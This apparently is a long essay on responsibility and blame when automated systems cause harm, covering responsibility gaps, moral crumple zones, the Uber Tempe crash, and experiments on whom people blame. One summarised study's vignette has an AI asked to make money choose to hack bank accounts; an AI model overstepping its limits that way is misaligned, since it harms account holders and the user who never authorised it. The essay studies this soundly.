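Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, thinks Königs's position contradicts itself, because anyone who admits there is a responsibility gap has already admitted a problem, just as there can't be a calamity that bothers nobody. This dispute is largely about the word "gap". Königs says in a note that if the definition of a gap includes the claim that somebody ought to be responsible, he will deny that gaps exist. Champagne's more substantial complaint is that nobody can "foresee and limit" what a truly autonomous machine does, so it is pointless to ask its engineer for more care. But he means autonomy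 that resembles free will, which is very different from a benefits system that an agency can test on old claims.

### Wanting someone punished

A gap may also be bad because people want to punish somebody and can't find anyone who deserves it. Danaher (2016) calls this a retribution gap in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*. He argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit, and that robots will cause more harm in total as we use more of them, even if each is safer than a human. In his view, robots can't deserve punishment, and their makers usually don't either, because retribution requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, not just ordinary negligence.

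His evidence for the desire to punish comes from anthropology and psychology. Every known society punishes, and in experiments people will accept a loss to punish someone who breaks a group's norms. They also tend to fit the punishment to the wrongdoing, even when they say they favour deterrence. Most of this evidence is about people punishing other people, so his claim that the desire extends to machines is a prediction.

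Danaher thinks it is much easier to fill a gap in compensation than a gap in punishment. The law can make companies pay without proof of fault, or the state can set up an insurance fund. Neither satisfies the wish to see someone suffer for what happened. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers punished, and fines for their banks were not enough. The benefits agency could pay the man everything it owed him, with interest, and still face calls for someone to be punished.

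Danaher admits that someone who believes in retribution has no reason to see a gap here, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Königs adds that it would be odd to wish for more blameworthy people just so that others could enjoy blaming them. The danger is that people who still want someone to punish may settle on a scapegoat, and the official is an easy target because her name is on the letter.

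People might take their anger out on the machine. Danaher gives the example of Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in a British sitcom, who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. He worries that manufacturers might deliberately build robots that attract blame to avoid it themselves. He also considers making senior managers answer for their robots as commanders answer for their troops. This would at least give managers fair warning and a reason to be careful, although he warns that such rules can clash with people's intuitions.

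### Choices that leave a stain

In his 2022 paper, Danaher argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. He starts from tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and either choice leaves a moral stain. For example, a doctor has the time and equipment to save only one of two patients, an 80-year-old and a 50-year-old. One can say that she has no duty to do the impossible, or work out which choice would save more years of healthy life, but she will probably keep thinking about the patient she lets die.

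Danaher describes three ways to cope with tragic choices. People can persuade themselves that the choice wasn't tragic (illusionism), hand it to someone else (delegation), or make it and live with it (responsibilisation). Delegating to another person only moves the anguish to them, but a machine feels none, so delegating to it can reduce the anguish overall, provided we don't then insist on finding a human to bear the responsibility. He claims only that delegating to machines is sometimes right, and he concedes that some machines make the burden heavier.

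The wrongful refusal fits this argument badly because it involved no tragic choice. The man was entitled to the money, and the system got a fact wrong. A council with one emergency flat and two homeless families is a better example. If a system ranks the families, the housing officer may feel less burdened. But somebody had to decide how the system should weigh a sick child against a longer wait, and that person made the tragic choice in advance for every family. Requiring the housing officer to sign the result would also restore the burden that delegation was supposed to remove, without letting her choose.

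The family that lost would not be wrong to ask for reasons either. Danaher's argument supports sparing people guilt over a decision much better than it supports excusing them from answering questions about it.

### The lorry driver

In *AI and Responsibility*, Maximilian Kiener builds on that difference between being guilty and having to answer questions, and finds a surplus of responsibility rather than a gap. He begins with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would still be appalled if the driver shrugged and told the parents that it was just bad luck and nothing to do with him. They may ask him to account for what happened, and he owes them a reply, even if he can say only that he did his best and failed.

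Kiener calls this strict answerability, "strict" because it requires no fault. He proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if she meets two conditions:

1. She caused the harm or contributed to causing it.
2. She already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

The driver meets both, since everyone who drives has a duty to guard against collisions. A strictly answerable person can avert blame by proving due care, whereas under strict legal liability such proof makes no difference.

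To support this, Kiener adapts an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you had a reason to take your children to the beach and didn't, you still have a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Likewise, the driver's duty to protect pedestrians remains after he fails to protect one. Answering to the parents is part of the next best thing, and refusing to answer would add disrespect to their loss. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a conclusive argument. Someone who follows Shoemaker would say the driver isn't answerable at all, because the accident reflects no judgment of his.

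With AI, a great many people meet both conditions. Programmers, testers, regulators, managers and users may all contribute to one accident, and all have some duty to guard against it. Kiener therefore thinks AI produces an abundance of responsibility. Being answerable is all or nothing, so someone who contributed only a little is still answerable, although their duty to reply may be weaker. He also doubts that we would still need to look for someone to blame once we had a fair practice of answering, unless the answers revealed a fault.

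That last claim is optimistic. The refused man might hear ten people truthfully say that they did their best, and still have no idea who can change the system. Their answers also wouldn't do much to satisfy the desire that Danaher describes.

### If the refusal would have gone out anyway

The official could appeal to the condition about causation by saying that her signature made no difference. Whether this excuses her depends on why it made no difference.

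In the simplest arrangement, her signature made a difference, because the refusal needed both her signature and the system's output, and nobody would have overruled her. Kiener calls this joint causation and thinks it is the most common pattern with AI. In that case, she and the programmer are each answerable for the whole refusal.

Suppose the official's manager would have reinstated the refusal if she had blocked it. In Kiener's parallel case, Dan's settings make a car speed up, and if they hadn't, a fault in Carol's backup system would have. Only Dan is answerable, because Carol's system never came into play. By the same reasoning, the official is answerable for the refusal, and her manager's readiness to overrule her doesn't make him answerable. This is uncomfortable, since he made her veto ineffective. But she only has to give an answer, and a truthful one would mention him. He may also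 have contributed in another way, by setting her workload.

Finally, suppose the software sends out every refusal at midnight, whether or not she has signed it. Her signature then causes nothing, so she doesn't meet the condition by signing. Kiener leaves omissions aside, and she omitted nothing if she had no means of stopping the refusal. He offers his two conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so she might still owe the man an explanation because of her post, though her signature would add nothing to that obligation.

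So "it would have happened anyway" excuses her if her signature had no effect, but not if her signature caused the refusal and something else would have caused it otherwise. Asking whether the man would have been refused without her can't distinguish these cases, because the answer is yes in both. That test would also excuse two assassins who shoot the same victim at the same moment, each with a fatal bullet, and Kiener rightly holds both fully responsible.

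The condition about obligation may give the official a better defence. Kiener says that specific duties depend on a person's role and expected skills. An agency can write "guard against wrongful refusals" into her job description, but she has less than a minute per claim and only a summary to read, so the duty may be largely nominal. The lorry driver couldn't have saved that child either, but his brakes, mirrors and view of the road let him guard against most accidents of that kind.

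Kiener acknowledges that an abundance of responsibility also creates a dilemma, because making everyone answer is impractical and picking out only a few people is arbitrary and unjust. He thinks people can ease the dilemma by volunteering to answer. An agency that appoints a signatory solves the practical problem, because the refused man now knows whom to ask. But if the signatory never agreed to answer for the others, the agency has singled her out, which is the injustice Kiener describes.

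## When the nearest person takes the blame

An official who has to answer for everyone else's part in a decision can easily end up taking the blame for it as well. The anthropologist Elish (2019) named this outcome in *Moral Crumple Zones*, using the term for cases in which people pin responsibility on someone "who had limited control over the behavior" of an automated system. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

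A person is a moral crumple zone only if people blame her more than she deserves. Elish documents the blame mostly through press coverage and official reports. Whether the operators deserved it depends on what they could see and do, so the details of the accidents Elish describes matter.

### Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally stopped the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure. The valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes should have replaced the lost water, but somebody had left them closed after a test two days earlier, and according to Elish, no indicator in the control room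 showed this.

The operators also had no gauge that directly showed the cooling water level. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They concluded that too much water was flowing and switched off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

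Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident primarily to human error. An Associated Press story later reported that the operators had made the accident far more serious because they "could not tell what was happening" inside the reactor. This is an odd reason to blame them, and the story mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it especially hard to control. Even the President's commission, which found systemic problems at the plant, wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

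The operators helped cause the meltdown, because the emergency pumps would have kept running if the operators had left them alone. But they have a good excuse under the knowledge condition, because they reasoned fairly sensibly from a misleading reading. The plant's managers have a much weaker excuse. They chose not to shut down the reactor even though the pipe had been giving trouble for weeks, and they had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. Elish observes that people generally use "human error" to mean the operator's error, although errors by designers and managers are human errors too.

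### Air France Flight 447

In 2009 an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to France crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot can't work without an airspeed reading, so it disconnected, and the aircraft's computers switched to a mode in which they no longer overrode commands that would make the plane stall. A plane stalls when it flies too slowly and with its wings at too steep an angle to the oncoming air.

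One of the two junior pilots at the controls pulled the nose up. Every pilot learns to push the nose down to get out of a stall, and for more than a minute the plane had plenty of height to recover. But the other pilot was pushing while the first was pulling, and neither could feel through the Airbus controls what the other was doing. The angle then became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning came back, and raising it silenced the warning again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

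French investigators listed several causes, including the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the crew's training and actions. American news outlets focused on the pilots. CNN explained only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew these pitot tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

This is a harder case than Three Mile Island, because the pilots had enough information to save the aircraft. Elish replies that others had left them badly prepared to use it. Both junior pilots had done most of their flying in planes they mainly monitored, and people lose skills they don't practise. She says automation has made flying much safer, but she objects that engineers and regulators treat the machine as the better pilot until something goes wrong, and then expect the human to outperform it.

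### The final authority

A US federal regulation makes the pilot in command of an aircraft "directly responsible" for its operation and the "final authority" over it. The wording has stayed the same for decades, and courts have consistently relied on it to decide who is liable. Meanwhile the autopilot has taken over most of the flying. Elish's point is that designers have shared out control of the aircraft between pilots and software, but nobody has shared out the responsibility to match. (Flight 447 was a French flight far from the United States, so the regulation illustrates her point and didn't settle that case.)

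The rule has some merit. Somebody has to have the last word in an emergency, and the rule at least gives the pilot authority along with the responsibility. It also assigns a role, which is different from assigning blame. The senior pilot of Flight 447 was out of the cockpit when the trouble began. Someone could consider him responsible for the whole flight and still find it strange to blame him for what a colleague did with the control stick.

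The rule becomes unfair when the person's authority is mostly formal. An Airbus's computers can override the pilot in normal mode, so the pilot's authority is not quite final. The benefits official has even less real authority over the claims she signs.

Certification makes the problem worse. Regulators certify autopilot software as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If an accident happens because people are bad at taking over suddenly, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed. An agency could do the same thing with a benefits system. If its contract describes the system as only making recommendations, then on paper an official, not the system, made every wrongful refusal.

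*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the danger lies in how the components and people interact. It criticizes much AI safety work for improving or testing the model by itself and leaving front-line developers and users responsible for the safety of the whole system.

In 2015 Tesla proposed that a car driving itself would change lanes only after the human signed off by clicking the turn signal. The click takes a fraction of a second, but it arguably makes the lane change the driver's own decision. Google's self-driving car project, by contrast, changed its focus after concluding that it couldn't reasonably solve the problem of handing control to a human in the most difficult moments.

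### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel to take over if the software failed. The news soon showed video of her looking down and then gasping. Within days, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against Vasquez. When Elish wrote her article, it wasn't clear whether Vasquez had been looking at a phone or at the touchscreen used to monitor the car.

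Later in 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) strongly criticizes both the company and the driver.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed it discarded her previous positions, so it never predicted her path. Its designers also had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them. With 1.2 seconds left, the software registered an emergency. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if that could still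 prevent a crash.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

That left Vasquez, who was alone in the car. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. A camera in each car filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Those they reviewed between April 2017 and February 2018 showed 18 drivers breaking the rule against phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings.

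Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she spent about a third of it looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to react in time to prevent the crash. It named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing cause, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

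Prosecutors treated the company and the driver very differently. The local prosecutor's office passed the case to another county because it had worked with Uber before. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), concluded in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons and sent the case back for a decision about other charges. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family.

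Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame, because with only one employee in the car a crash was bound to happen eventually. The defence also said she had been reading an Uber messaging program on her work phone while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat. That account differs from the NTSB's findings and from her original statement to its investigators that she had been using the car's tablet. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested any of these accounts.

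### How much of the blame was misplaced?

Readers of the NTSB's report may doubt that Vasquez belongs in the same category as the operators at Three Mile Island, who looked at their instruments and were misled by them. Vasquez knew that Uber banned phones, she could choose where to look, and looking at the road would probably have saved Herzberg's life. She meets the control and knowledge conditions well enough to deserve serious blame.

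She has a partial excuse. The NTSB calls her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning the slackening of attention that comes from watching a machine that rarely fails, and she had completed the same route in self-driving mode 73 times. The NTSB also describes one of her long glances at the phone as deliberate, and both descriptions can be true. But complacency excuses her less than it would someone whose mind wandered after half an hour of nothing happening, because she had a television show running from the start.

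The objection is right about Vasquez, but it doesn't follow that the blame went where it should. Vasquez and Uber can each be fully responsible, as Kiener's two assassins are, so the blame Vasquez deserves doesn't reduce Uber's. Vasquez could have prevented the crash by watching the road, and Uber could probably have prevented it by keeping the Volvo's automatic braking on. The NTSB's distinction between a probable cause and contributing causes doesn't measure shares of blame, because the agency states at the start of its report that it does not assign fault or blame.

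Vasquez may have got more blame than she deserved, and others may have got less. Probation is not obviously too harsh a sentence for her. It is easier to argue that people at Uber got too little blame. They removed the second crew member, switched off the car's automatic emergency braking and left the recordings unwatched, and they had time to think about these decisions. Uber paid a settlement, drew severe public criticism from the NTSB and had to stop its tests in Arizona, but Vasquez seems to have been the only person charged.

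If this is right, an operator can be at fault and still be a moral crumple zone, if the blame stops with her when it should go further. Elish's article is consistent with this, since she grants that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island led to the accident and made it worse, but objects to treating those actions in isolation.

The pilot who pulled the nose up on Flight 447 made a disastrous mistake, but he was almost certainly terrified. On Strawson's account, resentment is a response to indifference, and nothing the pilot did showed indifference to his passengers. One can accept that pilot error brought the plane down and still think he deserved very little blame.

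The benefits official could be in any of these positions. If she signs a wrongful refusal because the summary on her screen gets the man's income wrong, she resembles the operators at Three Mile Island. If she signs the batch while watching television, she seems more like Vasquez. Even then, Vasquez would have seen a woman in the road if she had looked up, while the official might have seen only the system's incorrect summary.

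### When blame reaches the manufacturer

Elish gives the Therac-25 as an example of an automated system without a moral crumple zone. This computerised radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses to patients in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician quickly typed a certain series of incorrect commands, the machine released radiation but displayed an error saying it had not. The technician would then give the dose again. The technicians were the people nearest to the harm, since they pressed the keys that delivered the overdoses. Yet the lawsuits went to the manufacturer, and the *New York Times* attributed one patient's death to a computer mistake.

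Comparing this case with the others, Elish finds several differences, which suggest three conditions under which a crumple zone is likely to form:

1. The accident is sudden and public, so that people settle on a culprit before anybody has investigated.
2. The operator knew, or could have known, that something was wrong, and seemed to be in a position to act.
3. The machine did what its makers designed it to do, so there is no defect to point at.

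The Therac-25 case met none of the three conditions. The overdoses came to light slowly, and by the time the press reported them, months of inquiry had already placed the fault with the manufacturer. The technicians could learn of the overdoses only from patients who complained of pain, and the software had a bug.

One counterexample can't show which of the differences mattered, but other cases suggest that publicity matters least. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes were highly public, yet Kroll and colleagues note that Boeing hadn't told pilots about important differences in a new subsystem, and the entire fleet was grounded for well over a year. The British Post Office, with little publicity, spent years prosecuting the people who ran its branches, one at a time, over shortfalls that its accounting software had produced. That software had bugs too, but the courts didn't know it. So the third condition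 is better stated in terms of belief, because the technology is protected when people think it worked, whether or not it did.

On this account, sign-off is well suited to producing crumple zones. A wrongful refusal is neither sudden nor public, but the signature makes it look as though the official could have acted, and the agency can truthfully report that its software followed the rules it was given. If the fault lies in the rule about back payments, checking the software for bugs won't reveal it.

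Removing the operator may not stop people from being blamed unfairly. Gil (2026), in *Uber’s Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area*, reports that Uber and two partners began testing cars with no safety driver in November 2026. If one of those cars kills someone, there will be nobody in Vasquez's position to blame. But Elish thinks other road users can be blamed instead. Google's early test cars were rear-ended surprisingly often, and the collisions counted as the fault of the human drivers behind them. She suggests that the cars may have driven more slowly or cautiously than those drivers expected. If so, the cars also contributed to the crashes, but only the humans were blamed.

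### Scapegoats, sponges and sinks

Several other terms describe people who take blame, or arrangements that make it disappear.

A scapegoat is someone whom others blame to protect themselves, usually knowing that she doesn't deserve it. A moral crumple zone can form without anyone intending it. The journalists who wrote about Three Mile Island were repeating what the company and the regulator had told them, not trying to protect the plant's designers. Elish also insists that her term is about the technology, which seems faultless because the operator seems faulty. If a minister sacks an innocent adviser over a scandal, the adviser is a scapegoat but not a moral crumple zone, because the sacking doesn't protect a machine's reputation.

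Elish uses "liability sponge" in passing for an operator who tends to soak up liability. That phrase describes only what happens to the operator. "Moral crumple zone" also describes what the arrangement protects, and it covers more than legal liability, since Elish writes mainly about how the public and the press assign blame. The pilots of Flight 447 died in the crash, so no court could try them, but newspapers could still blame them.

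The doctor Tom Lawton and his colleagues warned in 2024 that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for AI. Suppose a system recommends a dose, a doctor approves it and the patient is harmed. The patient's lawyers already know how to sue a doctor for negligence, while a claim against the software's maker may be slower and less certain. So the doctor or her hospital may bear the legal risk of a recommendation she had little means of checking. This worry is about how the law distributes risk before anything goes wrong. A hospital could largely fix the problem with a contract that requires the maker to pay, but newspapers could still name the doctor.

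Dan Davies's *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) describes "accountability sinks", which are close to the opposite of crumple zones. In an accountability sink, nobody takes the blame, because an organisation has handed a decision to a rulebook or a system that the people on the spot can't change. An airline passenger who has lost her seat can shout at the employee at the gate, but he didn't write the policy and can't depart from it, and her anger never reaches the people who wrote it.

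The benefits official could find herself in both arrangements. On ordinary days she is like the employee at the gate. When the refused man complains to her, she truthfully tells him that the system determined the result, and nothing changes. If a newspaper later reports that hundreds of people have lost their homes, she may be blamed because her signature is on the letters.

### Deserved responsibility and assigned blame

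Matthias worries that nobody is responsible and Elish worries that somebody gets the blame, and both can be right. A responsibility gap concerns the responsibility people deserve, which depends on what they controlled and knew, while a moral crumple zone concerns the blame that others give them. A person can therefore be blamed more or less than they deserve.

| | Others blame the person | Others don't blame the person |
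|---|---|---|
| **The person deserves blame** | Blame lands where it should: the manufacturer of the Therac-25 | Someone gets away with it: Three Mile Island's managers, in the early press coverage |
| **The person doesn't deserve blame** | A moral crumple zone: an official blamed for a refusal she had no way of recognising as wrong | Nobody is wronged: the technician whose vehicle fell into a hole on Mars |

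The table doesn't show differences of degree, which matter in Vasquez's case. She belongs in the top left for her own conduct, while people at Uber who deserved blame belong in the top right. A responsibility gap exists when everyone involved belongs in the bottom row, yet it seems that somebody should be in the top row.

A gap can easily turn into a crumple zone. Suppose the benefits agency tested its system carefully, but the system wrongly refused the man because of an unusual combination of payments that no reasonable tester would have tried. Nobody deserves blame, but the man has lost his flat, and his family and the local newspaper want to know who did this to him. This is Danaher's retribution gap. The only name on the letter is that of a person who officially could have overruled the system, so that person may get the blame.

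Blaming her doesn't close the responsibility gap, because she doesn't deserve the blame. But the family may feel that somebody has been held responsible for what happened, and the agency has less reason to ask whether it should use the system at all.

People can become moral crumple zones even when there is no responsibility gap, though. At Three Mile Island, managers deserved blame, but the operators took it. If someone further up is at fault, the agency should investigate properly and stop treating the signature as the end of the inquiry. If nobody is at fault, even a perfect investigation won't find a culprit, and the official's best protection is an agency that will say so publicly, pay the man and explain what went wrong.

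An agency that worries about responsibility gaps may appoint a signatory for every decision. If it also gives her the evidence, time and authority to stop a wrongful refusal, she may deserve whatever blame she gets. If it gives her only the duty to sign, she may be blamed without deserving it, and the case moves from the bottom right of the table to the bottom left.

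## Whom people blame when a human and an AI fail together

Elish based her account of moral crumple zones on a handful of accidents. Accidents can show that the nearest person sometimes takes the blame for a machine's failure, but not whether people blame that person more because a machine was involved. Psychologists test this with vignettes, short invented stories about something going wrong. They change one detail, such as whether a worker's partner is a person or an AI, and compare whom readers blame.

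Whom people blame depends largely on what they know about who made the bad choice, so results vary across experiments. In some, people blame the human more when the partner is an AI. In others they mostly blame the AI, and in a few the AI makes almost no difference.

### Two members of a loan team

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments about a bank. In the first, participants imagined approving loans in a team of two. Half of them had a human colleague and half had an AI system. They then learned that customers had complained of discrimination and that an audit had found their team responsible, but nothing in the story showed which member had made the mistake. Each participant moved a slider between 0 (not responsible) and 100 (responsible). The later experiments changed the mistake, or asked about another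 employee instead of the participant. These are the average scores for the human:

| Participants | Mistake | Who is judged | With a human partner | With an AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 41 | 48 |
| 602 | Falsified client finances | Another employee | 51 | 65 or 66 |
| (same experiment) | Wrong file numbers | Another employee | 54 | 65 |
| 296 | Loans too large to repay | Oneself | 48 | 59 |
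| 601 | Discriminatory lending | Another employee | 55 | 64 |
| (same experiment) | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 45 | 56 |

The human got between 7 and 14 points more blame when the partner was an AI. The largest shift may be 13, because the paper gives two slightly different averages for the falsified finances. People blamed themselves less than they blamed others, but the shift appeared in both cases, and the seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference.

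Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is perceived autonomy. People see an AI as working within limits somebody else set, so they assume the human was the one free to question or overrule it. In the second experiment, perceived autonomy accounted statistically for a little under half of the shift. But participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some of them may have been justifying a verdict they had already given. Neither a threat to people's sense of worth at work nor a belief that the AI had less of a mind than a colleague explained why they took on more responsibility.

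The researchers did not preregister the experiments, meaning they didn't publicly commit to an analysis before collecting the data. Still, the shift appeared in all four, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

The shift may not be unfair. Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split of blame as the right answer, because the story gave no reason to suspect either partner. But on most philosophical accounts an AI system can't deserve blame, so only the human on the team could. Whether she does depends on whether she could have noticed and stopped the discrimination, and the story didn't include that information.

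The slider also let participants divide responsibility only between the human and the AI, so they could not blame the bank or the AI's developer. The experiments therefore show that people shift responsibility from a machine to its human partner, but they do not show the other half of Elish's claim, that people excuse the developer.

### When readers know who made the choice

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) got the opposite result with a different story, in which a user asks an AI system to make money and the system does it by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants rated the user and the AI separately on scales from 0 to 100, giving the AI 78 for blame and the user 45.

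In a second experiment, with about 160 people, Carro and Lagnado varied whether the user or the AI chose the goal and the method. When the user told the system to hack the accounts, the user's rating was 87 and the AI's was 47. When the user only set the goal of making money, the user's rating was 50 and the AI's was 74. The ratings hardly changed when the AI also chose the goal.

These results fit with the loan experiments better than they seem to. Carro and Lagnado told their readers who had made the bad choice, and the readers mostly blamed whoever that was. Nyilasy and colleagues did not say who had made it, so their readers had to guess and tended to assume that the human was in charge.

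When an agency wrongly refuses someone benefits, most outsiders will also have to guess how the decision was made. If the agency says that its system only "recommends", they will probably assume that the official made the decision, even if she had less than a minute to decide and was given an incorrect summary. A public record of what the system did and what she could see might protect her better than any general statement about who is accountable.

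It might not protect her completely. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking, participants consistently judged the human to be the greater cause, even when the AI had done the same thing in the other story.

Older research on cars also gave mixed results. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that when a human and an automated driver shared the driving and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated one less. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more. The results probably differ because people in Awad's study could blame a careless human in the same car.

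Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that people blamed an AI system, its developers and its users just as much whether or not the system was explainable. An explanation could still help the official catch the error or answer the man whose claim she refused.

### Where the machine's share goes

A court can't hold an AI system at fault, so jurors who blame one have to shift that blame to another party. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American mock jurors to divide the fault for an accident among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. The jurors divided the fault again after learning that the AI couldn't bear legal fault. About 36 percent of the jurors had at first given the AI some of the fault in at least one case.

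Three jurors in a case about a leaked manuscript began by dividing the fault identically: 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. When the AI was removed from the division, one juror moved its whole share to the company. Another raised the remaining shares in proportion, to 12 percent for the victim, 47 for the company and 41 for the user. The third gave the victim 25 percent, the company 30 and the user 45, so the company had a smaller share than when the AI was included.

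Jurors had blamed the AI in 97 verdicts. In 71 of these, part of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user. This count is based on the assumption that the company should have absorbed the whole share, which is debatable. Counting only verdicts in which the victim's or user's share rose more than proportionally leaves 26 out of 95. Some of those changes may just be second thoughts, since no comparison group answered twice without learning anything new.

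Even so, this supports Elish more directly than the loan experiments do, because some jurors shifted the machine's share of the blame to other people even though they could have blamed the company. But these stories involve someone using an AI, so the results may not apply to an official who signs off on a decision a system has already made.

### Overseers with only one option

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) varied how many actions people could choose from and asked how responsible they felt. The 274 participants watched ten short flights by a delivery drone. In each flight something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, which left some participants with six actions and others with four, two or one. The correct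 action was always available in the first nine flights, but in the last flight every action led to a crash.

Participants who were allowed only one action felt less responsible than those allowed two, four or six. They also felt that they had understood less and contributed less to the crash, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. There were no significant differences among participants allowed two, four or six actions.

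An official who can only approve is in much the same position as the participants with one action. Those participants could also choose not to act, but that couldn't save the drone, and across all the groups people chose it in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. Likewise, if the official won't sign a refusal but can't pay the claim either, the man still can't pay his rent. The experiment suggests that she won't feel very responsible for what she signs, which is a problem for an agency that hopes a signature will make officials take more care.

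The agency could easily make her feel more responsible without giving her more control. It could add a button marked "refer for review" that sends the claim to a queue nobody reads. Faas and colleagues call such options pseudo-choices and warn that designers may be tempted to use them.

They took their results to show that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. But nobody could have prevented the last crash, and participants with two or more available actions still felt more responsible than those with one. They may have been thinking of the earlier flights, in which they had made more mistakes. Or the appearance of a choice may be enough to make people feel responsible. If so, an official with a useless button might blame herself for refusals she could not have stopped, and an outsider who saw the button would probably blame her too.

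### Doctors who follow or overrule an AI

An official who really can overrule the system worries instead about whether following it is safer for her. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments about doctors.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, analysed the answers of about 1,350 US adults who read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and her doctor accepts or rejects the advice. The treatment harms her in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision:

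| Dose the doctor gave | The AI recommended it | The AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Five times the standard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Doctors scored about 1.2 points higher when the AI supported the dose they gave, whichever dose that was. Giving the standard dose raised their score by less than that, so a doctor who gave five times the standard dose with the AI's support scored higher than one who gave the standard dose against its advice.

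In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans in 2023. The four situations came out in the same order, but the AI's support raised ratings by only about 0.4 points this time. They also asked 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts rather than juries. The doctors were more forgiving overall. When the AI recommended standard care, all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept its advice than to reject it. When it recommended something unusual, accepting and rejecting its advice got similar ratings.

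People judge a doctor more harshly for missing something if the doctor overruled an AI that had found it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist sued over a missed diagnosis. When the radiologist had missed a brain bleed and the story mentioned no AI, about 56 percent sided with the patient. That share fell to half when an AI had also missed the bleed, and rose to nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

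Those mock jurors had a point, because an AI's alert is a sign that something may be wrong, and a doctor who ignores it has a weaker excuse under the knowledge condition. But an alert is weaker evidence if the AI often raises false alarms, and jurors may not know how often it does. Telling participants about the AI's errors made them more lenient toward the radiologist. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, learning how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

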